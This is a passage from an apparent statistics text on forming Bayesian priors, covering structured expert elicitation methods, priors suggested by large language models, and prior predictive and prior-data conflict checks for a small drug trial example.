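SHELF, the Sheffield framework, relies on discussion. A facilitator trains the experts, who then declare any interests and describe their expertise and the evidence they will use. In Williams and colleagues' study of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, two of the three experts had helped write the grant application for the trial.

Each expert then privately gives limits, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a distribution to each set of answers. The group sees all the curves and discusses why they differ. Adams might explain that two treatments had already failed in most of his patients, while Baker had treated newly diagnosed patients. After checking the trial's entry criteria, both may want to change their estimates.

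The experts may still disagree after the discussion. The facilitator therefore asks the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. An expert can accept that the observer would give another expert's experience some weight without giving up their own opinion. The facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answer and revises it after feedback, as with a single expert.

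The observer's distribution can reflect reasons that no pooling formula includes, such as the difference between Adams's and Baker's patients. But nobody can check what an imaginary observer would believe, and a confident speaker can sway the group. If the experts split into two camps, Williams and colleagues suggest letting each camp produce its own distribution, then analysing the two separately or pooling them.

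### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, reduces the influence of confident speakers. The experts usually don't meet. Each answers separately, the facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* considers the reduced social pressure a major strength. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* objects that Delphi and committees try to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree.

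The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) avoids that problem by combining the final answers with a formula. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a best estimate and lower and upper limits, then states how confident they are that the true value lies between those limits. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and encourages the experts to question one another's reasons and clear up ambiguous wording. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

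To compare intervals with different confidence levels, the analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80%. The usual adjustment is linear, so a 60% interval becomes 80/60, or 1.33, times as wide, although the factor should be 1.52 for a normal distribution. The method also does not specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or a mode, so an analyst who needs a prior has to ask more questions.

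Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA by email with 14 questions about future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as what the density of coral-eating starfish would be on one reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups answered the first round, and 58 completed the second. Thirteen of the questions could later be scored.

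In the first round, the median error score (lower is better) was 0.042 for individuals and 0.032 for group averages. After discussion the groups' score fell to 0.027, so averaging accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Pooling the judgements of all 58 people gave no better results than groups of five to nine.

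Part of the gain came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, then changed this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so participants might have improved somewhat just by reconsidering their answers.

The study also gives a reason not to choose experts by reputation. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. When participants nominated experts, they named men about twice as often as women, although the typical woman's intervals contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the typical man's.

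### Cooke's classical model

If reputation is a poor guide, the analyst can test the experts instead. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, named for its resemblance to classical significance testing. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

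The experts answer test questions from their own field, also called seed or calibration questions. The analyst knows the true answers or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them. For the drug trial, a question might ask what percentage of patients responded in an unpublished trial of a related drug. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and the true answer should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

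The calibration score measures how well the results match those probabilities. If sₖ is the share of the N true answers that fell in bin k, then

T = 2N · Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom. The score is thus a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are correct. It is close to 1 for an excellent match and close to 0 for a bad one.

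An expert could achieve a good match with very wide intervals, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's answers and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. If an expert's bin k takes up a share rₖ of this range,

information score = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the answers to one question run from 5% to 55%, so the extended range is 0 to 60%. Adams's three values are 20, 30 and 45, which give a score of 0.54. Baker's are 25, 30 and 35, which give 1.31. A third expert, Clark, says 5, 40 and 55 and scores only 0.10.

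An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In the table, the experts have answered ten questions, and their average information scores equal those just calculated.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.444 | 71% |
| Baker | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 0.132 | 21% |
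| Clark | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 8% |

Baker is overconfident, since four truths fell outside her 90% intervals when only one was expected. Clark is cautious and gets less weight for being uninformative. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores vary much more. If six truths had fallen outside Baker's intervals, three on each side, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.0018 and she would have had almost no weight.

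The analyst also sets a cut-off, α, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. To choose α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting linear pool as another expert, and keeps the pool with the highest product of scores on the test questions. A cut-off of 0.2 would remove Baker and leave Adams with 89% of the weight. The cut-off is also part of a proof that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs.

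Suppose Clark's prior for the new drug has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The pooled mean is then 0.36 with equal weights, 0.33 with the weights in the table, and 0.31 with the weights after removing Baker.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected 45 panels with 521 experts and about 67,000 elicited distributions, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading. In 44 of the 45 panels, the performance-weighted pool had a higher product of calibration and information than the equally weighted pool. Performance weighting gave all the weight to a single expert in 15 panels.

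These numbers overstate the advantage. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens scored the pools with the same formula and questions they had used to set the weights. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

Colson and Cooke ran such a test on 33 later panels, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. They set the weights using 80% of the questions, scored the pool on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. The typical ratio of the two pools' combined scores was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring. The ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across panels.

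Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower distributions. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool had about twice the information score of the equally weighted pool but only about 75% of its calibration score. An analyst who mainly fears an overconfident prior could therefore reasonably choose equal weights.

The test may also favour narrow distributions. About half of the panels had ten questions, so eight set the weights and only two tested the pool. Calibration is hard to judge from two answers, so the information score has more influence on the combined score. Colson and Cooke reply that having few test questions affects both pools equally. This is true of the calibration scores, but having few questions also brings those scores closer together, which makes a difference in calibration harder to detect.

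Earlier tests, which left out one question at a time, found a smaller advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, which chance could explain, and a later analysis of 40 panels found no significant difference. Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the data, the two get equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5. The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because the two experts are wrong in exactly opposite directions.

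*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used the Delft data to test a Bayesian method for combining experts, developed for use with Delphi. It compared methods by their log-score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the true value. The Bayesian method beat a randomly chosen expert, equal weights and the classical model on most questions, though its advantage was smallest over the classical model. Performance weights may therefore be better than equal weights but still not the best way to use the test answers.

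### SHELF compared with the classical model

Williams and colleagues describe their study as the first direct statistical comparison of SHELF and the classical model. Three experts answered ten test questions about motor neurone disease, first alone and then as a SHELF group. For the classical model, the researchers used nine questions to weight the experts' answers to the tenth.

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
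|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF had the best score on two of the three measures. However, the SHELF group had already thought about every question once, so the comparison favours it. With three experts and ten questions, the result is suggestive at most. The paper's printed formulas also differ from Cooke's. In them, both scores compare the experts' probabilities with the true answers, and the degrees of freedom depend on the number of questions instead of the number of bins. If the calculations followed those formulas, the study didn't test the standard classical model.

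One expert's results show how discussion can help. This expert gave very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, possibly because of the change of scale. The classical model gave the expert no weight, but would have given them the largest weight, 0.45, without those four questions. In the SHELF meeting, the group discussed the questions and the answers moved closer together.

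### Objections to test questions

Performance weights are useful only if success on the test questions carries over to the real question. Cooke and Goossens agree that answers to general-knowledge questions don't predict performance in an expert's own field, and advise against performance weighting when analysts can't find relevant questions. A study of space debris tested experts on how many particles entered orbit in particular years, figures they didn't know.

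True answers to the real questions seldom become available, but in a Dutch study of property rents they did a year later, when the firm's actual rents were known. The 16 test questions concerned city-wide rent indices. Over all 31 quantities, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. This is encouraging, although the 31 include the 16 test questions used to set the weights. The weights were also fragile. For eight of the test questions, leaving out that question alone changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another.

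Relevant questions are hardest to find for new treatments. Williams and colleagues couldn't ask about the new diagnostic test because the experts had helped collect all the data on it, so they asked about existing methods. An analyst could ask Adams and Baker about related drugs, but errors on closely related questions can share a cause. If a new scanner made tumours look smaller in several of the trials, every expert would underestimate the response rates in those trials, and the calibration score would count each underestimate as a separate mistake.

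Calleo (2026) simulated dependent questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed 5%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction divides T by the ratio of the actual to the effective number of questions. With a ratio of 1.5, Baker's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and her weight from 21% to 37%. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

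It is also unclear how many questions are enough. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a study for the World Health Organization, says that 8 to 15 are typical and that adding more has little effect on the weights. But Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten questions can expose a seriously overconfident expert but can't rank two reasonably good ones.

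Even so, the model often gives a few people nearly all the influence. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. For a set of imaginary patients, the estimated risk of death within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights. Cooke and Goossens tell clients that an expert with zero weight still has value, because the others have already supplied the same knowledge. That explanation can't apply to an expert who disagrees with everyone else. Readers need to see that expert's distribution to judge whether the exclusion was reasonable.

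Most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months. That work would change little in the 40-patient trial, where combining Adams, Baker and Clark gives a posterior mean after 18 responses of 0.43 with equal weights and 0.41 with the weights in the table. A company with three similar experts and 40 patients could use equal weights and spend the time on the discussion. Test questions are easier to justify when the experts disagree widely and there will be no trial data to correct their estimates.

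## Asking a language model for a prior

Recruiting, training and testing experts takes weeks. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can suggest a prior in seconds. It has learned from a vast amount of text, including medical and scientific papers.

Most studies of this idea concern regression. The analyst rescales the outcome and every predictor to have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then gives the language model the name and a one-line description of each predictor, but none of the data, and asks for the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior on its coefficient. An ordinary program combines these priors with the data by Bayes' theorem, so the suggested standard deviation matters as much as the mean.

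It is safer to ask a language model only for the prior than to paste the data into the prompt and ask for the posterior directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models working without a reasoning step don't update accurately, even when a simple formula gives the exact answer.

### Combining answers to many rephrasings

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) describes the best-known recipe. A language model rewrites each of the two parts of a prompt ten times, which gives 100 combinations. Each combination produces a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, and the prior is a mixture of the 100 normal distributions with random weights. This is linear pooling, so disagreement between the answers widens the prior.

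The main test of AutoElicit was to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, using private data from home sensors that recorded their daily activity. The data included 371 days with a confirmed result. With priors from AutoElicit, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That prior is a weak baseline, since other standard priors adapt their width to the data. The language models tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo, are also long out of date.

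### How confident the suggestions are

*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small version of ChatGPT on two public data sets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. Each language model had to propose a moderately informative and a weakly informative set of priors, justify both and say how much confidence each deserved. All three put more confidence in the moderately informative set.

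Riegler and colleagues scored each prior by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate that the data alone would give. If the data give an estimate d with standard error s, and the prior has mean m and standard deviation σ, the score is

ln(σ/s) + (s² + (d − m)²)/(2σ²) − ½

Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises misplaced confidence more than vagueness. A prior centred on d but ten times too wide scores 1.8, while one as narrow as the data but centred three standard errors from d scores 4.5.

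| Prior | Average score, heart disease | Average score, concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, moderately informative | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| Claude, weakly informative | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Gemini, moderately informative | 4.04 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, weakly informative | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, moderately informative | 2.38 | 22.50 |
| ChatGPT, weakly informative | 4.19 | 3.73 |

The moderately informative priors had the right sign for every predictor, but many were too narrow. On the heart disease data, the weakly informative priors from Claude and Gemini did better. On the concrete data, the moderately informative priors from those two models did better, so overconfidence was common but not universal. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, which is unsurprising because both data sets were large enough to outweigh them.

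In a larger study, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, up to 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. All the language models were overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the language model and its settings. They seem to be worse than people, whose 90% intervals can contain the truth as little as half the time, though the questions were different. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve the results.

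An analyst who has similar questions with known answers can measure how far off the language model usually is and widen its new intervals to match. Hobor and colleagues needed at least 15 such questions for each language model and subject. They say the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula adds and subtracts that multiple of the *whole* width, so the true factor is 4 to 10.

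Overconfident priors can still contain information. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's prior was about as informative as five observations. Estimates that combined priors from OpenAI's o4-mini with 5 to 30 real observations beat those from a flat prior in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the sample size. A language model's confidence gave little indication of its accuracy.

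### Whether the language model has already seen the data

If a language model's training text included the data set the analyst is about to use, or a tutorial that printed the fitted coefficients, using the prior the model suggests may count the data twice. A test on that data set will then make the method look better than it would on a new problem. Riegler and colleagues used two public data sets, from 1989 and 1998, so their tests can't rule this out.

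One solution is to use private data, as Capstick and colleagues did. Renda and colleagues instead built statistics from random combinations of conditions, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. Probably nobody has published that figure, but someone who knows the subject can estimate it.

Working analysts face the same risk. If the results of the 40-patient trial are already on a public register, a language model may have learned them, and its "prior" would then be partly based on the 18 responses.

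### Zou and Liu's tests

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) is the most careful study so far. It Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors. For each main data set, they drew a small training sample, often just 20 rows, fitted the regression under each prior and predicted the outcomes for other rows. They repeated this 100 times, using the same splits for every prior. The comparison included empirical Bayes priors, which are centred on zero and have widths estimated from the data.

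To find out where the benefit came from, they replaced the predictors' names with labels like "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, so any gain must come from the names. This test doesn't distinguish knowledge of the subject from memory of the data set. Zou and Liu therefore collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both language models had finished training. With 20 training sales, Gemini's prior gave a prediction error 5.8% lower than the best competitor's. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared with 100.

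A language model could not have memorised those sales, but it could have remembered how house prices usually behave. A further test used three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, without stating the formulas. Gemini gave the right sign for every relevant variable and exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but the sizes were wrong.

On older data, Claude's prior reduced the error by only 0.8% for diabetes and increased it by about 25% for Californian house prices. A few extreme test points caused that increase, and without them Claude's prior was the best.

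Zou and Liu then tested Gemini's prior on 18 outside problems, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 training rows, the prior clearly helped on six problems, reducing the error by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on the other four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic data sets whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated. An analyst with real data and accurate descriptions might therefore expect better odds, but the largest losses were still much bigger than the largest gains.

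### Why twenty answers are no better than one

Zou and Liu found that language models made nearly the same errors each time, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between rephrased prompts and between the two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer, because averaging reduces only the error that differs between answers.

Suppose each answer has a standard error s, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The average of K answers then has variance

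s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With ρ = 0.95 and K = 20, the standard error is 0.98s. An analyst who treats the answers as independent would multiply the 20 distributions together, each with full weight, and get a standard deviation of s/√20, or 0.22s. That prior is more than four times too narrow, and its 95% interval would contain the truth only about 35% of the time. Asking more often narrows the prior further without moving it closer to the truth. In Zou and Liu's diabetes data, the share of true coefficients inside the 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20 answers pooled in this way. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this false precision, but using 100 prompts doesn't make its centre more accurate.

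Much of the shared error arises because the language models mostly gave the effect of each predictor on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes the effect of one predictor with the others held fixed. For two standardised predictors with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation r, the effect of the first on its own is β₁ + rβ₂. Suppose the number of bedrooms has a coefficient of −0.1, floor area has a coefficient of 0.6, and their correlation is 0.8. The effect of bedrooms on its own is then −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, which has the wrong sign for the coefficient. Zou and Liu tried asking explicitly for effects with everything else held fixed and supplying the correlations, but this hardly helped.

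The same confusion may explain why all three language models in Riegler and colleagues' study greatly overestimated the effect of age on heart disease. The study's regression also included maximum heart rate, which falls with age and so accounts for part of age's effect.

### Letting the data set the spread

Since the stated spreads are unreliable, Zou and Liu suggest keeping only the centre and choosing the standard deviation τ that makes the data most probable. This is empirical Bayes with the language model's answer in place of zero. When the p predictors are uncorrelated and each least-squares estimate zⱼ has standard error s, the solution is

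τ² = Σⱼ(zⱼ − mⱼ)²/p − s², or zero if this is negative

where mⱼ is the suggested centre. Take eight coefficients with a standard error of 0.2. If the squared differences add up to 0.4, τ is 0.1 and the data get 20% of the weight. If they add up to 4, τ is 0.68 and the data get 92%, so a bad suggestion loses most of its influence.

Zou and Liu tested this on problems with randomly drawn coefficients, where Claude's suggestions could be right only by luck. With 20 observations, using Claude's prior with the spread it suggested made the log-loss (the average of −ln of the probability given to each outcome) 0.095 worse than using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Estimating the spread from the data reduced this gap to 0.023, and using a robust mixture reduced it to 0.010. This is a severe test because the competing prior was close to ideal for these problems. Compared with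 a prior twice as wide, only the version with Claude's suggested spread did worse.

This protection can make predictions worse. On three data sets where the centre was good, the language model's own spread gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% better than the fitted spread. On the outside problems, the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best choice in hindsight, while a rule that accepted or rejected each suggestion outright was up to 13.9% worse.

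Most of these results come from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stronger language models may give better centres, but Zou and Liu did not test whether the errors of the strongest ones are as closely correlated.

### Favourable results from medicine

Medical studies have reported larger benefits, but their numbers don't support that claim well. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) compared two radiation schedules in 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each reviewed the literature and suggested a prior for the hazard ratio, the death rate under the newer schedule divided by the rate under the standard one. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible, and producing them took minutes instead of weeks.

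The reported posteriors, however, look as if the analysis never used these priors. With a nearly flat prior, the hazard ratio was 2.76 (interval 1.0 to 10.4). On the log scale this is roughly 1.02 with a standard error of 0.6, much less precise than any of the suggested priors. The last column shows the result of the usual formula for combining a normal prior with an estimate.

| Source of prior | Prior median | Reported posterior median | Posterior median by the formula |
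|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 2.71 | 1.1 |

Evans and colleagues conclude that all the priors give the same answer, a probability of about 97.5% that the newer schedule is worse. With the priors from Gemini and Grok, however, the formula gives about 84%. The study shows that chatbots can quickly produce priors that a specialist accepts, but it does not show that those priors improved the analysis.

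Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, estimate that a trial could need 66 fewer patients if it used priors from a language model. They modelled side effects in a prostate cancer trial and took the hyperpriors from a language model. With 80% of the training patients, the predictions scored −4.093, compared with −4.103 for an established prior with all the patients. That difference of 0.010 is much smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was more than 0.1. In their table, five of the twelve language-model priors did better than the established one, one tied and six did worse, although they write that all of them did better.

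A more ambitious approach is to ask the language model for the whole analysis. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) described problems in everyday language and had a language model write about a thousand complete Bayesian models for each, priors included. Domke then weighted each model by p(y), the probability it had given to the observations. He invented the problems to avoid any that the language model had memorised. In one, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. A plain average of the models gave a 57% chance of rain the next day, and the weighted average gave 79%, because one model that allowed for runs of wet days received nearly all the weight. The weighted answer seems sensible, but, as with Bayes factors, a good model could receive little weight because its prior was carelessly wide.

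### Using such a prior

An analyst can reasonably treat a language model's answer as a first draft of the prior's centre. One answer is enough, and the analyst should report the prompt, the language model's name and the full reply. The draft is most useful when there are only a few dozen observations, the predictors have meaningful names and the subject is well documented. With more data, zero-centred priors with widths set from the data predict about as well.

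The prior's spread should come from somewhere other than the language model. In a regression with several coefficients the data can set it, but the 40-patient trial has only one unknown rate, so its data can't. Suppose a language model suggests a response rate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Taken literally, that prior carries as much information as 90 patients, more than twice the size of the trial, and gives a posterior mean of 0.38. Hobor and colleagues' correction would make the prior at least four times as wide. At four times the width, it carries as much information as about 5 patients, and the posterior mean is 0.44. The figure of 5 patients happens to match Renda and colleagues' estimate for such priors.

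When a language model suggests a prior for a drug trial, the studies behind the suggestion are probably more useful than the suggestion itself. The analyst can ask the model which trials it relied on, check that they exist and that the model described their results correctly, and then build the prior from those results. A regulator can inspect the trials, and an oncologist can judge whether the patients in them resemble those in the new trial.

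## Testing a prior and reporting how much it matters

The same tests apply to a prior from old trials, an expert panel or a language model. Before the data arrive, the analyst can simulate data sets from the prior and check whether such data could occur. Once the data are in, the analyst can check whether they would have been surprising under the prior, and whether another reasonable prior would lead to a different conclusion.

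### Simulating data from the prior

A prior predictive check turns a prior into imaginary data, which people can judge more easily than parameters. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, illustrate it with a model of fine particles in the air around the world. Satellites cover the whole planet but measure the particles indirectly. Ground monitors measure them directly, but there were only 2,980, with few in Africa, central Asia or Russia. The model therefore predicts what a monitor would read from the satellite estimate:

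y = β₀ + β₀ⱼ + (β₁ + β₁ⱼ)·x + error

where y is the logarithm of the monitor's reading and x is the logarithm of the satellite estimate. The terms β₀ⱼ and β₁ⱼ give each world region j its own line, and they vary between regions with standard deviations τ₀ and τ₁.

Gabry and colleagues began with the kind of priors that some statisticians recommend as vague. The intercept β₀ and the slope β₁ each had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The variances τ₀² and τ₁² had inverse-gamma(1, 100) priors, which put the median of each τ at 12. None of these numbers looks alarming alone. The table adds the sources of uncertainty one at a time for a satellite estimate of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, where x is 3.0.

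| Uncertainty included | Standard deviation of y | Reading one standard deviation above the centre (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 10 | 22,000 |
| Intercept and slope | 32 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Intercept, slope and regional differences (τ = 12) | 49 | 3 × 10²¹ |

The last figure is nearly 3 trillion kilograms of dust per cubic metre of air, which is denser than a white dwarf star. Much of the excess comes from the slope, which the model multiplies by 3. The rest comes from the logarithmic scale, where adding 10 to y multiplies the reading by 22,000.

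Satellite estimates are roughly right, so a more sensible prior centres the intercept on 0 and the slope on 1. Gabry and colleagues gave both a standard deviation of 1, and gave τ₀ and τ₁ half-normal priors with scale 1. Where the satellite estimate is 20, simulated readings still exceed 22,000 about 6% of the time, although even severe city smog rarely goes much above 1,000. Gabry and colleagues write that a prior should put no probability on completely implausible data sets, and by that standard these priors are still too wide. Data from thousands of monitors will correct most of the excess, but will help least in regions with few monitors.

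A check can also make a good prior look bad if the simulation leaves out part of the experiment. In *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood*, Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman (2019) examined a task in which people pump up a balloon to earn a larger reward but risk bursting it. Simulations from the priors ran to 200 pumps, while the real participant never went beyond 10. But the simulated balloons never burst, whereas the real ones burst with a probability of 0.10 to 0.20 at each pump. Even at 0.10, only about one balloon in 200 would survive 50 pumps. With bursting included, the priors looked reasonable. The mistake is easy to make because an analyst can correctly leave the chance of bursting out of the likelihood. That chance is known, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem, like the factor of 6 in the coin example.

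### Box's check for prior-data conflict

For the 40-patient trial, the equally weighted linear pool of Adams's and Baker's priors has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109. It forecasts 14.4 responders with a standard deviation of 5.3, which no oncologist would call absurd. In the trial, 18 of the 40 patients respond.

Prior-data conflict means that the data would have been surprising if the prior were right. In 1980 George Box proposed measuring the surprise with the prior predictive distribution. When the prior is roughly normal with mean m and standard deviation s₀, and the study gives an estimate d with standard error s, the calculation is

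z = (d − m) / √(s₀² + s²)

p = 2 · [1 − Φ(|z|)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The denominator includes both the uncertainty in the prior and the random error in the data. For the trial,

z = (0.45 − 0.36) / √(0.109² + 0.079²) = 0.09/0.134 = 0.67

and p is 0.50. If the prior were right, half of all trials would land at least this far from its mean, so there is no sign of conflict.

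Penn reports the same p-value for this example, along with a "surprise index" of 0.67, but that number is z. Penn's formula for the index divides the distance by the prior's standard deviation alone, which gives 0.09/0.109, or 0.83. The software's output for Beta(7.6, 14.1) has the same error, with 0.79 where the formula gives 1.00. Neither error changes the verdict. Penn also warns that the package's five measures of conflict all depend on the same distance and spreads, so their agreement is not five independent pieces of evidence.

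At the usual 0.05 threshold, the check would flag the prior if 4 or fewer patients responded, or 25 or more. A bad prior can easily pass. If the true response rate were 0.60, which is 2.2 standard deviations above the prior mean, the check would fail to flag the prior slightly more than half the time.

### What a conflict shows

A small p-value indicates that the prior, the model and the data don't fit together, but it doesn't identify which of them is wrong. In the sex-ratio study, the prior had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the estimate was 8 ± 3.3 percentage points. Box's check gives a z of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.017. Given the demographic evidence behind the prior, the problem is more likely to be in the survey. Because the prior is so narrow, the check is nearly the same as an ordinary test of no difference, which gave a p-value of 0.015.

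Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, recommend testing the likelihood first, because no prior can correct a bad model. They also follow Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov, who argued in 2006 that a test of the prior should use only the features of the data that determine the likelihood. In the trial, that feature is the number of responders. If the first 18 patients had all responded and the next 22 had not, the order would be strong evidence against a constant response rate, but it would not help us judge whether 0.36 had been a good guess.

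A prior can pass a check for conflict with the data and still be a poor one. Under a flat prior on the response rate, every result is equally likely, so Evans and Moshonov's p-value is always 1. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) notes that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis. An analyst who widens a prior until the p-value is no longer small may therefore only have made the test useless.

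The posterior may not reveal a conflict between the prior and the data. Suppose Adams had expected a response rate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If 18 of the 40 patients respond, Box's check gives a p-value of 0.007. The posterior mean is 0.30, well away from both the 0.20 he expected and the 0.45 observed, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.045. If 8 patients had responded, as he expected, the standard deviation would have been 0.039, so the conflict leaves him only slightly less confident.

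Nott and colleagues would investigate a conflict between the prior and the data even when the data outweigh the prior. Such a conflict shows that something went wrong when the experts or the analyst formed the prior, and the same mistake could affect the next study.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

A prior can agree with the data and still decide the conclusion, so the analyst also needs to try others. In 1994 David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar suggested analysing a trial with priors that represent opposing views. A sceptical prior is centred on no benefit and makes large benefits unlikely. An enthusiastic prior is centred on the benefit that supporters hope for. A minimally informative prior adds almost nothing to the data. If the sceptical and enthusiastic priors lead to the same conclusion, readers with views in between should accept it too.

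These priors can also help a committee decide whether to stop a trial early. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends the sceptical prior for deciding whether to stop for success, and the enthusiastic prior for deciding whether to stop for futility. The committee then stops only when the results would persuade the people least inclined to accept them.

In the 40-patient trial, the standard treatment has a response rate of 0.30, so the sceptic's prior has its centre there.

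| Prior | Mean and standard deviation | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Pooled experts | 0.36, 0.109 | 0.42 | 97% |
| Flat | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.45 | 98% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.45, 0.08 | 0.45 | over 99% |

The drug is probably better than the standard treatment under all four priors. But if the company has to show a probability above 97.5% that the drug is better, it succeeds only with the flat and enthusiastic priors.

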